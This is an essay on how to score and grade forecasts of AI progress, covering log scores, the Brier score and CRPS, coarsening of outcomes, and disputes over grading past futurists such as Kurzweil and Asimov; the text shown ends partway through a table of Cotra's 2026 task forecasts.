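Let x be the detailed outcome that happened and A the group that contains it. By the definition of conditional probability, p(x given A) is p(x and A) divided by p(A). Since x lies inside A, "x and A" is just x. So p(x) = p(A) × p(x given A), and taking logarithms gives

log p(x) = log p(A) + log p(x given A).

A judge can repeat the split, going from decade to year to month, and the parts will always sum to the same total.

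The Brier score does not add up this way. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.4 to A1, 0.4 to A2 and 0.2 to B, where A1 and A2 together make up group A, and A1 happens. In its original form, which adds the squared errors over all outcomes, the Brier score gives:

- All three outcomes: (0.4 − 1)² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.56
- A against B: (0.8 − 1)² + 0.2² = 0.08
- A1 against A2, given A: (0.5 − 1)² + 0.5² = 0.50

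The two parts sum to 0.58, not 0.56. That gap is small, but the same problem can reverse a ranking. Suppose two forecasters both think A2 is nine times as likely as A1, but one gives group A 60% and the other gives it 90%. If A1 happens, both were equally wrong about the detail, and the second was closer on the group. Yet the second has the worse Brier score on the three detailed outcomes, 1.49 against 1.34, because most of the extra probability on A went to A2. Under the log score, the second forecaster is ahead by log₂(0.9/0.6) = 0.58 bits, all from the broad question. The Brier score's penalty for putting a high probability on the wrong outcome is defensible, but it makes the value of the detail depend on the forecaster's confidence in the group, so a judge can't score the two separately.

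Polson and Zantedeschi (2025), in *Entropy-Regularized Inference*, prove that only the log score meets three requirements:

- **Locality:** the score depends only on the probability given to what happened.
- **Strict propriety:** only honest reporting gets the best expected score.
- **Aggregation coherence:** the score on the detailed outcomes equals the score on the groups plus the score within the group that happened. Their illustration is that predicting a continent and then a country within it should earn the same total as predicting the country directly.

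The core of the argument is short. By locality, the score is some function s of a single probability. If a group has probability r and the outcome has probability t within it, aggregation coherence requires

s(rt) = s(r) + s(t) + C,

where C is a constant. Differentiating with respect to r gives t × s′(rt) = s′(r). Setting r = 1 turns this into s′(t) = c/t, where c stands for s′(1), and integrating gives s(t) = c ln t + d. Strict propriety makes c positive, so that a higher probability on the truth earns a higher score. The remaining choice of c and d only sets the units and the zero point.

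Their proof takes a different route and has a gap. It starts with two outcomes, where propriety requires p × s′(p) = (1 − p) × s′(1 − p), and concludes that s′(t) = c/t. That doesn't follow, because the Brier score also meets the condition. With s(t) = −(1 − t)², both sides equal 2p(1 − p). The theorem still holds, because the additive equation is enough to make the score logarithmic. With three or more outcomes, locality and propriety are enough without aggregation coherence, a 1979 result that *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) restates.

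The logarithmic score is essentially the only proper score that depends only on the probability a forecast gave to what happened. This dependence, called locality, is the requirement most open to dispute, because it rules out any credit for probability placed on outcomes close to the actual one.

### Credit for near misses

If an Automated Coder arrives in 2029, a forecast of 2030 was more useful to most people than a forecast of 2045. The log score ignores the difference if both forecasters gave 2029 the same probability. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes it into account. Let F(t) be the forecaster's probability that the event happens by time t, and y the time when it does happen. Then

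CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt,

where 1{y ≤ t} is 1 if the event has happened by t and 0 otherwise. At each date, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "Has it happened yet?", and the integral adds these up over all dates. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that for a forecast of a single date, the CRPS is simply the size of the error. The result for an arrival date is therefore in years, and lower is better.

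Here are four invented forecasts, scored at the end of each year, for an arrival in 2029.

| Forecast | CRPS | Log score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 45% on 2028, 10% on 2029, 45% on 2030 | 0.41 | −3.3 |
| 10% on 2029, 90% on 2035 | 4.86 | −3.3 |
| 50% on 2028, 50% on 2030 | 0.50 | −∞ |
| 100% on 2035 | 6.00 | −∞ |

The top two forecasts tie under the log score, although one was much closer. The third does very well under the CRPS even though it ruled out the year the event happened. Du objects to this kind of result, showing that when two forecasts have the same two-peaked shape but different centers, the CRPS can favor the one that gave the outcome no probability, as long as the outcome falls near that forecast's median. Waghmare and Ziegel, however, point out that the log score harshly penalizes a low probability at the outcome, even if the forecast was close overall.

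Football analysts have had the same argument. Constantinou and Fenton wanted to reward probability on a draw when the home team wins, because a draw is closer to a home win than an away win is. One of their examples is a home win with these two forecasts:

- Forecast α: 57% home win, 33% draw, 10% away win
- Forecast β: 60% home win, 20% draw, 20% away win

They considered α better, even though β gave more probability to what happened. The ranked probability score, the version of the CRPS for ordered categories, also favors α, with 0.195 against 0.200 for β (lower is better). They argued that α would have been more useful to a gambler betting against an away win. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, replied that no single match can show which forecast was better, because that depends on the true probabilities. In simulations, the log score also identified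 a set of perfect forecasts faster than the ranked probability score or the Brier score did. This is a good reason to use the log score to find out which forecaster knows most, although no set of AI forecasts will be perfect. The gambler's need matters too, but coarsening can meet it. If a judge merges "home win" and "draw", α gave the merged category 90% and β gave it 80%, which puts α ahead by 0.17 bits on the log score.

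Credit for near misses makes sense when the outcomes have an order and larger errors do more harm. A government that needs several years to prepare for automated research would lose little from a forecast that was one year off and a great deal from one that was fifteen years off. The CRPS has no sensible meaning for questions such as which company will automate research first, or by which technique, because no wrong answer is naturally closer to the truth than another.

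If an AI timeline forecast gives any probability to "never", F stays below 1 forever and the CRPS is infinite, so the judge has to compute the score only up to some date, such as 2100. The ranking can also depend on how the judge measures time. Suppose that in 2026 one person predicts 2028 and another 2033, and the event happens in 2030. The first forecast is closer in years, with an error of 2 rather than 3, but the second is closer by the ratio of predicted to actual waiting time, because 7/4 is less than 4/2. The log score avoids this problem, since Du shows that rescaling the variable doesn't change its comparisons.

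The choice of score can decide whether a broad or a narrow forecast wins. In one of Du's examples, the outcomes follow a bell curve, and two forecasters have the right center but curves that are twice and half the true width. The wide forecast scores better under the log score, by an average of 0.71 bits, but the narrow one scores better under the CRPS, averaging 0.61 against 0.66 (lower is better). Du warns that neither score always favors wide or narrow forecasts. Rankings can depend on the score even when forecasts are perfectly calibrated. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) construct two perfectly calibrated series of forecasts in which one does at least as well as the other under the Brier score but worse under another proper score.

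An important exception arises when two forecasters are calibrated and one has all the information in the other's forecasts. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2018) shows that the better-informed forecaster then does at least as well on average under every proper score. So a calibrated forecaster who knows the period and something about the year will, on average, score no worse than a calibrated forecaster who knows only the period.

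When Metaculus revised its scoring system, it considered switching to a score that gives credit for near misses. Its users were split, and it kept the log score. For AI arrival dates, the best practice is probably to report the log score as the main result, because it can be split into a score for the broad claim and a score for the detail, and to report the CRPS as well to show how far off the dates were.

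### What the broad forecaster left unsaid

In the example, S's final deficit of 0.32 bits depends entirely on spreading G's probability evenly across the four years. S gave a probability of 10% to 2029, which is a fifth of G's 50%, so G scores higher only if the judge assigns more than a fifth of G's probability to that year. If the judge thought arrival was more likely in later years and weighted the four years 1:2:3:4, S and G would tie. The 0.49 bits on the broad question would not change. A judge should therefore publish the broad result separately and say which assumptions would change the total.

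An even spread is a natural default for a few neighboring years, but it isn't possible for an open-ended group such as "2032 or later". For that group, the judge needs another reference, perhaps an earlier survey or a simple model.

Sometimes the forecasts have no useful groups in common. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder, from the AI Futures Project, is mid-2028, while Halstead gives 60% by January 2030. Taken by themselves, these forecasts divide the outcomes at different dates, so they share only the group that contains every outcome. By the conjunction rule, Kokotajlo's probability for an Automated Coder by January 2030 must still be at least 50%, since that period includes everything before mid-2028. If one arrives by January 2030, Kokotajlo's score relative to Halstead's is between log₂(0.5/0.6) = −0.26 and log₂(1/0.6) = +0.74 bits. If none does, Kokotajlo can be at most log₂(0.5/0.4)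 = 0.32 bits ahead and might be far behind. A range is less satisfying than a single number, but calculating it requires no assumptions beyond what the two forecasters said.

Surveys raise the same problem on a larger scale. In Grace and colleagues' survey, each respondent who answered about a milestone gave three pairs of a year and a probability. To draw a full curve, analysts fit a distribution to each response and combine the results. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgment calls. The room for judgment can be large. The combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Those two points alone allow any probability between 10% and 50% for arrival by 2037. If the milestone has arrived by then, the log scores for the two ends of that range differ by 2.3 bits.

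### Forecasts without probabilities

Some forecasters say how possible each outcome is without making the numbers add up to 100%. *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps* (2026) works through a forecast that rates six outcomes at 0.05, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.1 and 0. The highest rating is only 0.6, which the paper treats as an admission of 40% ignorance. If the outcome rated 0.6 happens, the score depends on what the judge does with that admission:

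- Ignore it and divide by the total of 1.35. The outcome gets 44.4%, a loss of 1.17 bits.
- Set 40% aside as "don't know" and divide up only the remaining 60%. The outcome gets 26.7%, a loss of 1.91 bits.

The paper favors setting the 40% aside, arguing that the forecaster would otherwise get credit for confidence they never claimed. But this adds 0.74 bits to the forecaster's loss whatever happens, so they would score better by hiding their ignorance. Spreading the 40% evenly over the six outcomes seems fairer. The actual outcome then gets 33.3%, for a loss of 1.58 bits.

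Many AI forecasts give a single date. Weather models also produce single values, and *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons* (2025) converts these into calibrated probability distributions before comparing the models by their CRPS. The conversion requires a large set of forecasts and outcomes to show how far each model's values tend to be from the truth. Nobody has such a record for the arrival of an Automated Coder. A judge can still use the CRPS by treating a bare date as certain, in which case a prediction of 2031 for an arrival in 2029 scores 2 years. The log score would be minus infinity, which is too harsh on someone who never claimed to be certain.

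### Who chooses the groups

A judge who picks the groups after seeing the outcome can often pick the winner too. For example, a third forecaster, T, gave 50% to 2028–2031, including 30% to 2029. After an arrival in 2029, S is 0.49 bits ahead of T on the period, but T is log₂(0.30/0.10) = 1.58 bits ahead on the year. The rule of merging no further than necessary prevents this. S and T both gave a probability for 2029, so the judge should compare them on that year.

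The rule has a drawback, because the broader forecaster chooses the question on which both are scored. If G had said only that an Automated Coder was 98% likely by 2100, and S had given that 99%, an arrival in 2029 would put S ahead by just 0.01 bits. G would have avoided a bad result by saying almost nothing. A judge can expose this by reporting G's information gain over a reference, which will be small for a claim that everyone already accepts.

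Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes coarsening in regular use. Questions about dates have a limited range, and if the answer falls outside it, Metaculus scores forecasters only on the total probability they gave to dates beyond that limit. It also adds a small, uniform amount of probability across the range, so that nobody can score minus infinity when the answer falls inside it.

The groups must be fixed and must not overlap, so that honest reporting is the best strategy. Until its 2018/19 season, the influenza forecasting contest FluSight used a modified log score that counted all the probability within a set distance of the outcome, as *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) recounts. This gives credit for near misses but lets forecasters score better by lying. Suppose a forecaster thinks 2028 and 2030 equally likely and rules out 2029, and the score allows an error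 of one year either way. An honest forecast gets log₂ 0.5 = −1 whichever year is right, while a false claim of 100% for 2029 gets a perfect 0.

### Many claims from one scenario

A scenario may contain dozens of claims that all depend on fast AI progress. Adding up their log scores as if they were separate forecasts would count the same success or failure many times. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) points out that the sum measures how probable the forecaster considered the whole set of outcomes only if those outcomes are independent.

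Suppose an author gives 80% to each of ten claims and believes that they will all come true together or all fail together. If they fail, the separate scores sum to 10 × log₂ 0.2 = −23.2 bits. But the author gave this joint failure 20%, so it should score −2.3 bits. Adding the separate scores exaggerates success by the same factor. If all ten claims come true, the author should gain 0.68 bits over a rival who shared that belief but gave each claim 50%, yet the separate scores sum to a gain of 6.8 bits.

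The identity behind coarsening also solves this problem. The log score of a whole sequence is

log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ given x₁) + log p(x₃ given x₁ and x₂) + …

In the example, once the first claim has failed, the author is certain that the others will fail too, so their failures add nothing. *Use of the likelihood for measuring the skill of probabilistic forecasts* similarly notes that when weather forecast errors persist over time, comparing forecasts on the whole sequence may give a different result from adding up the separate scores.

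Scenario authors would have to publish these conditional probabilities for this to work. If they give only a separate probability for each claim, a judge can give related claims less weight, as Metaculus does for highly correlated questions in its tournaments. Weighting each of the ten claims by a tenth gives the right answer when they all come true or all fail together, but when the claims are less closely related, the weights are a matter of opinion. It is safer to score only the few claims that depend least on one another.

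### Forecasts about different events

Coarsening can't help when two people have forecast different events, such as the arrival of an Automated Coder and a change in export policy. Since one question may have been much easier, the judge can compare only how much information each person added to a reference forecast for the same event:

information gain = log₂(forecaster's probability for what happened ÷ reference probability for it).

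Consider again the 99% forecast on the 2035 claim, which came true, and the 2% forecast on the March 2027 claim, which failed, with the ladder's 80% and 1% as references:

- The 99% forecast gains log₂(0.99/0.80) = 0.31 bits.
- The 2% forecast loses log₂(0.99/0.98) = 0.01 bits. If the claim had come true, it would have gained 1 bit.

Bits are useful because they are the same unit for every question. *A Probabilistic WxChallenge Proposal* (2025) recommends them for a weather contest because organizers could add a new question, such as one on ice accumulation, without deciding how to weight it against inches of rain.

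One Metaculus score, the Baseline score, compares a forecast with an even spread of probability across the options. On yes-or-no questions, it is the information gain in hundredths of a bit. A forecaster who gave 80% to the right answer gets 68 points, since log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.68. For multiple-choice questions, Metaculus rescales the score so that a perfect forecast earns 100 points regardless of the number of options. A perfect forecast on eight options gains 3 bits over an even spread but earns the same 100 points as a perfect yes-or-no forecast, which gains 1 bit. Comparing forecasts of different breadth therefore requires converting the points back to bits.

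The Peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question. Metaculus considers it a natural way to compare people who answered different questions, because it adjusts for difficulty. The score can't fully adjust for the quality of the competition, so a forecaster may get a high score by choosing questions that attract weak opponents.

Any choice of reference affects how a forecast scores. *Mind the Baseline* compared forecasts of COVID-19 and influenza against ten kinds of reference model and found that the choice strongly affected the results. Skill scores, which give the share of a reference's error that a forecast removes, also depend on the reference. When forecasts about AI concern different events, a lead of a few tenths of a bit could easily come from a weak reference on one of the questions, so the judge should check whether the lead remains when the reference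 is changed.

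## Grading forecasts that were stated in words

The scores described so far need probabilities, but most broad technology forecasts are prose without numbers. Someone has to decide what each forecast meant and whether it came true, and these decisions can greatly change the result. The futurist Ray Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions and counted 127 (86%) as correct or nearly correct. The software engineer Dan Luu graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions and found 4 of 59 (7%) correct.

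### Wording that a judge can check

Luke Muehlhauser reviewed old forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and found that many were too loosely worded to judge. Two of the checkable ones were:

- From 1980: the world's population will grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000.
- From 1972: the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air will reach 380 parts per million by 2000.

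Two of the uncheckable ones, both from 1964, were:

- Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988.
- A central data storage facility "with wide access" will be in use between 1971 and 1991.

The uncheckable forecasts have dates, but their terms are too vague to check. There is no agreed level of accuracy at which a weather forecast counts as "reliable". "Wide access" could mean thousands, millions or billions of people, and the internet reached those numbers of users in different decades.

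Grading even a precisely worded forecast takes judgment. In 2000 the world had about 6.1 billion people and about 370 parts per million of carbon dioxide, so both checkable forecasts were roughly 3% too high. A judge who allows a 5% error would accept them, but one who requires the exact figure would not. The data needed to grade a forecast can also be missing. One 1967 forecast was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and older by 2000, but the two sources researchers found disagreed substantially, and one counted people from age 15.

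Muehlhauser notes that a "human judge" could make almost any loose forecast precise. The wording stays loose, and the judge decides at the deadline whether the forecast came true. A forecaster who gives 70% to "AI will have transformed science by 2035" is then predicting a 70% chance that the judge will say it has. Muehlhauser warns that this is often prohibitively expensive. It also works best when the forecaster and the judge agree on the arrangement in advance, which nobody did in 1964. People who grade old forecasts have to act as judges without that agreement.

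### From prose to verdicts

A grader should start by listing every claim, because forecasters tend to remember their hits. In 2022 the research firm Arb Research gathered 475 files of nonfiction by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, about a third of what they had published, and searched them for every prediction, both by pattern-matching and by hand. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, explains that the project left out their fiction to test the writers on something they were not famous for. Luu used a Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited as proof of the 86% figure, so nobody could accuse Luu of choosing the failures.

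Many sentences contain more than one claim. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 claims for volunteers to judge. One claim was that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and another was that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer who marked the first false and the second true later wondered why they were separate, since the second was trivial. By these marks, Kurzweil scores one out of two if the claims are graded separately and zero out of one if they are graded together.

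Luu kept compound claims together and required every part to be true. Kurzweil had predicted that by 2019 "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use. Neural networks were, but Luu marked the prediction wrong because the word "and" required both. By the conjunction rule, a grader who keeps compound claims whole should expect a lower hit rate from the same forecaster than one who splits them. But splitting can count one mistake several times, as with the ten linked claims of a scenario. A reasonable compromise is to split claims whose parts could come true separately and note which parts were easy and which depend on one another.

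The grader then has to choose a reading with the help of the surrounding text. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb marked this wrong, even though people reached space in 1961, because the passage was about elderly people retiring to the Moon. Dates often have to be interpreted too. Most of the three writers' predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

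Graders should also interpret every claim by the same rule. Luu counted the prediction that people could give spoken commands to computers in 2009 as a hit because this was technically possible, while saying that it was a miss in spirit. But Luu marked "virtual artists" wrong for 2019, even though the claim was arguably true technically, because it was not true in spirit. Grading by the literal wording or by the spirit is defensible if the grader does the same throughout. The best way to stay consistent is for someone to write down how each claim will be read before anyone looks up what happened.

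The choice of judges also matters. Armstrong used nine direct volunteers and a separate group recruited through a website called Youtopia. The direct volunteers rated 42% of the predictions true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, while the Youtopia group's figures were 30% and 57%. Both groups rated the same predictions on the same scale, so changing the judges alone lowered the share rated true or weakly true by 12 points. Luu doubts that readers of an online forum make good judges, but gives Arb some credit for checking its contractors' work and paying anyone who found an error. One reader objected when Arb marked Heinlein's claim that a giant radar net would control all aircraft as right. Arb changed the rating to ambiguous, but the reader still thought the claim was wrong.

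Grading scales range from three points to five. Armstrong's ran from 1 for true through 3 for "cannot decide" to 5 for false, and Arb used right, wrong, and "ambiguous or near miss". A better scale would separate near misses from ambiguous claims, because a near miss is a clear claim that narrowly failed, while an ambiguous claim may have no correct verdict.

The grader should report how much the judges agreed on each claim. When Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 predictions for 2019, the ratings for a typical prediction had a standard deviation of 0.97, where 0 means full agreement and 2 means an even split between "true" and "false". The volunteers were unanimous on only five predictions, all of which they judged false. They disagreed most about whether computing was so widespread that a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue". High disagreement is good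 evidence that a claim was worded vaguely, and averaging the ratings into one verdict hides that disagreement.

### What the gradings found

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed how the list had turned out. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes the method. Eight experts rated each forecast independently:

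1. Bingo: a truly remarkable prediction that came true
2. Okay: a good prediction that came true
3. Not yet
4. Oops: just wrong
5. What were they thinking?

A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. The rating scale mixes how impressive a forecast was with whether it came true, so one expert's "Bingo" could offset another's "Not yet". The experts agreed most on plainly worded forecasts, such as direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and least on ambiguous ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

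Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the grades as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

| Forecasts | Grader | Claims | Judges | Counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, for 2000 | Albright | 100 | 8 experts | about 45% |
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | Armstrong | 172 | 9 volunteers | 42% |
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | Armstrong | 172 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% |
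| Kurzweil, for 2019 | Armstrong | 105 | 34 volunteers | 24% |
| Kurzweil, mostly for 2009 and 2019 | Luu | 59 | Luu | 7% |
| Asimov | Arb Research | 66 | contractors | 44% |
| Clarke | Arb Research | 325 | contractors | 47% |
| Heinlein | Arb Research | 67 | contractors | 32% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. Armstrong's are shares of ratings and include "weakly true", while Albright's and Luu's are shares of predictions. The figures for the three writers leave out everything ambiguous. None of the percentages shows whether the forecaster did well, because none of these projects had a convincing baseline for how hard the claims were.

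Comparisons within one grading are safer than comparisons across gradings. Albright reports that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with no more than 50% in any other field. The same panel judged all of them, so a difference in strictness probably doesn't explain the gap. The gap suggests that information technology was easier to predict in those decades, perhaps because its costs fell steadily.

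Grading can also reveal overconfidence if the text indicates how confident the forecasters were. Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion calling it very likely before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser considered whether they meant that they expected 90–95% of the innovations to happen or only that they thought 90–95% of them had a good chance. He favored the first reading because the book has a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Those odds, from 1:5 to 5:1, correspond to probabilities from 17% to 83%, so if everything on the main list was more likely than that, each item must have had a probability above 83%.

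With 45% of the forecasts coming true, giving each of them 92.5% would have earned a Brier score of

0.45 × (1 − 0.925)² + 0.55 × 0.925² = 0.47,

which is almost twice as bad as the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Karnofsky accepts that past futurists were overconfident but considers this a separate matter from whether they could make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. The distinction is sound, and it means that a reader can use an overconfident forecaster's ideas while ignoring the stated confidence.

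### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

Karnofsky concluded that the three writers' record looked "fine", and rated Kurzweil's between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu considered this far too generous and accused Karnofsky of repeatedly rounding up. The disagreement matters for AI because Karnofsky was defending long-range forecasts of transformative AI against the objection that nobody can predict so far ahead.

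One of Luu's objections is that a near miss is still a miss. Arb's counts show how much this matters:

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Rate if the last group is left out | Rate if it counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Even this harshest treatment lowers the writers' scores by only 4 to 9 points. Patrick Dixon, the best of the futurists Luu could score, got 10%. To bring the three writers' combined rate down to 10%, a grader would have to throw out 139 of their 171 hits as too vague to grade, or turn 125 of them into misses. Luu objected to many of the hits but gave no count. He also accepted that the writers did significantly better than the futurists once near misses counted against them. So vagueness probably explains some of the remaining gap,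 and the rest may come from a stricter reading of clear claims or from real differences between the forecasters.

The treatment of doubtful claims matters far more for Kurzweil. Of the ratings Armstrong's volunteers gave his predictions for 2019, 24% were "true" or "weakly true", and 12% were plain "true". Luu rejected both figures, partly because volunteers could skip predictions, and instead averaged the ratings for each prediction. Only 3 of the 105 averages, about 3%, rounded to "true".

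That is a very demanding test, because if eight judges out of ten say "true" and two say "false", the average is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true", and Luu counts the prediction as a miss. Luu says one could argue for using the most common rating instead. By that rule, 14 of the 105 predictions were true, or 13%, which is very close to the 12% that Luu called nonsensical. The same volunteers' ratings can therefore give any figure from 3% to 24%. No figure in that range is a good record, and Karnofsky reports that false ratings outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

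The strongest defense of Karnofsky's gradings is their purpose, which was to test whether thoughtful people can say anything non-obvious about the distant future and be right fairly often. He chose the writers for their fame as novelists and counted only predictions at least 30 years ahead. In 1964, for example, Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a crewed expedition would be in the works. On difficult, dated predictions about technology, Asimov had five hits, one miss and four that were ambiguous or near misses. If Karnofsky had counted only claims with a named metric and a deadline, he would have had to exclude almost everything written before 1980 and could not have answered his question.

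The weak point is judging which predictions were not obvious when they were made. Another of Asimov's hits was a telephone with a screen for seeing callers and reading documents, which Karnofsky would have found impressive even in 2004. Gizmodo points out that a skeptic could call this a common trope, because people made dozens of videophone predictions in the 1950s and 1960s and Bell Labs was already working on the technology. Arb's scorers rated difficulty by guessing how far a claim departed from conventional wisdom at the time. Clarke was right on 58% of the decided claims they rated difficult but only 47% overall. Hard claims should fail more often, so the ratings may not have measured difficulty very well.

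Luu's strongest argument is that hit rates for loose and precise claims aren't comparable. Loose claims are easier to satisfy, so a 45% hit rate on them is weak evidence of how often precise claims, such as a date for automated research, will come true. Arb wrote that the predictions were usually very vague and that almost none named a year, a technology and a metric. Yet it marked one passage "unambiguously right" even though the passage only asked whether computers would make professional sports less interesting. Luu shows how much lenient grading can raise a score with nine predictions that the programmer Steve Yegge made in 2004. They scored 4.5 out of 9 when graded as written, and between 7 and 8 when given credit for being right about the general direction.

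Luu also responds to the defense that Kurzweil scored low because his predictions were bold. That would be a fair excuse if his correct predictions had been bold too, but they were mostly dull, such as that the world economy would keep growing without a global collapse. A forecaster who gets only a few safe predictions right has given no evidence of foresight about bold ones.

Luu is right that the two kinds of hit rate shouldn't be compared with each other, and Karnofsky is right that loose predictions can still be informative. Luu agrees that scoring vague claims and near misses has value, but says it is a different exercise. Someone deciding whether to trust a month-by-month AI scenario should look at strict gradings. Generous gradings are more relevant to a broad claim, such as that AI will automate most research within decades, provided the claim was not already obvious.

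Strict grading gives forecasters no credit for expressing uncertainty in words like "may", a drawback that neither side dwells on. Luu refused to score predictions that something "may" happen, which is fair because such predictions are true whatever happens. A grader can reward both caution and accuracy only if the forecaster stated a probability.

### Right about trends, wrong about products

Some of Kurzweil's defenders say he had the trends right and the products wrong. One reader of Armstrong's results thought Kurzweil greatly overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. Speech recognition and everyday machine translation arrived only shortly before 2019, and few people in 1999 would have predicted them by extrapolating from the methods of the time. But Kurzweil also predicted that carbon nanotubes would replace silicon in computers by 2019, and they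 haven't. *Futurism’s Track Record* similarly suggests that futurists in general judged technical feasibility fairly well, but were often too optimistic about dates and poor at predicting details and social effects.

This view describes the software predictions well, but some of the trends were wrong too. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. Luu puts the actual gains at the time at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and they did not accelerate as predicted. A correct trend can also lead to a bad forecast, as when Dixon expected phone lines to get cheaper and concluded that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005.

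A grader can give credit for a trend by treating it as a separate, broader claim. The prediction that neural networks would be in wide use by 2019 was right, but the same prediction about genetic algorithms was wrong, as was the claim about nanotubes. The forecaster must have made or clearly implied the broader claim, because otherwise the grader can keep loosening a failed prediction until it matches what happened.

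The defense that Kurzweil was right but early is testable only with a specific delay. Most of his claims would stay true once they became true, so his score should rise over time whether or not he had any insight into timing. If he was ten years early, most of his predictions for 2019 should be true in 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he thought, they should be true in 2039.

### Does half credit reward vagueness?

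The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them. From 2018 to 2025 it made 69 predictions that it has since graded as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. Its hit rate depends on the partials:

- No credit: 33/69 = 48%
- Half credit: (33 + 6.5)/69 = 57%
- Left out: 33/56 = 59%

Giving partials half credit makes a much larger difference in the latest set, from 2025. With two hits, five partials and three misses, the score is 20% if partials get no credit and 45% if they get half credit. The authors grade their own forecasts and advise readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion", but they publish a justification for every verdict and leave the original wording unchanged.

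Giving half credit to claims that judges can't decide rewards vagueness. A forecaster who makes ten clear predictions, four of which come true, scores 4 out of 10. If three of the six failures had been worded too vaguely to judge, the score would have been 5.5.

| Treatment of undecided claims | All ten clear | Three failures made vague |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 40% | 4/7 = 57% |
| Half credit | 40% | 5.5/10 = 55% |
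| Count as misses | 40% | 4/10 = 40% |

Forecasters often know which of their predictions are risky, and if undecided claims get half credit, they can raise their expected score by wording those predictions vaguely. A clear claim with a 30% chance of being true earns 0.3 points on average, while a claim so vague that it always gets half credit earns 0.5. The same incentive applies to any claim that is less likely than not, which includes most bold ones. Counting undecided claims as misses removes the incentive, but it also penalizes forecasters whose wording was clear when they wrote it.

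The State of AI Report uses partials differently, for predictions that were right in direction but failed a specific condition, such as the size of an event or the company involved. One of its forecasts, about on-device AI, picked the right trend but missed by naming the wrong company, Apple. Half credit for such a claim rewards breadth, because it gives credit for an easier claim inside the one that failed. It doesn't reward vagueness, because the original claim was precise.

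This can still flatter a forecaster. Suppose a trend is 90% likely to continue, and the chance that it continues through one named company is 10%. With half credit for the trend alone, the forecast earns

0.10 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.50 points on average,

the same as a precise claim with an even chance of being right. Attaching a daring detail to a near-certainty therefore looks like real skill. The remedy is to grade the trend and the detail separately, as with coarsening, and to ask how surprising each of them was.

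Timing causes similar problems. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. It graded this a miss in 2019, although chips were at the center of US export controls by 2022. Its authors think a one-year forecast should be marked wrong if the event happens later, and they are right. The later events support a broader claim, which the report did not make.

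Asking forecasters for probabilities would deal with vagueness. The forecaster gives a probability that a judge will accept the claim, several judges vote, and the grader averages the Brier score over their votes. The best probability to give is the share of judges who will accept the claim. With that answer, the score is 0 if the judges all agree and 0.25 if they split evenly, which is the same as answering 50% to everything. Vague wording that divides the judges therefore worsens the best score the forecaster can get, and no one has to decide what a partial hit is worth.

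### Ten forecasts for 2026

In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra assigned probabilities to tasks described in ordinary words. In each of five areas, Cotra named a task that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), gave their status on August 13.

| Area | 80% task | Status | 20% task | Status |
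|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Not done, but close | Make a film of festival standard, over ten minutes long | Not done |
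| Making games | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the trashiest ones on sale | Probably done | Make a text game or visual novel as good as an admired one | Not done |
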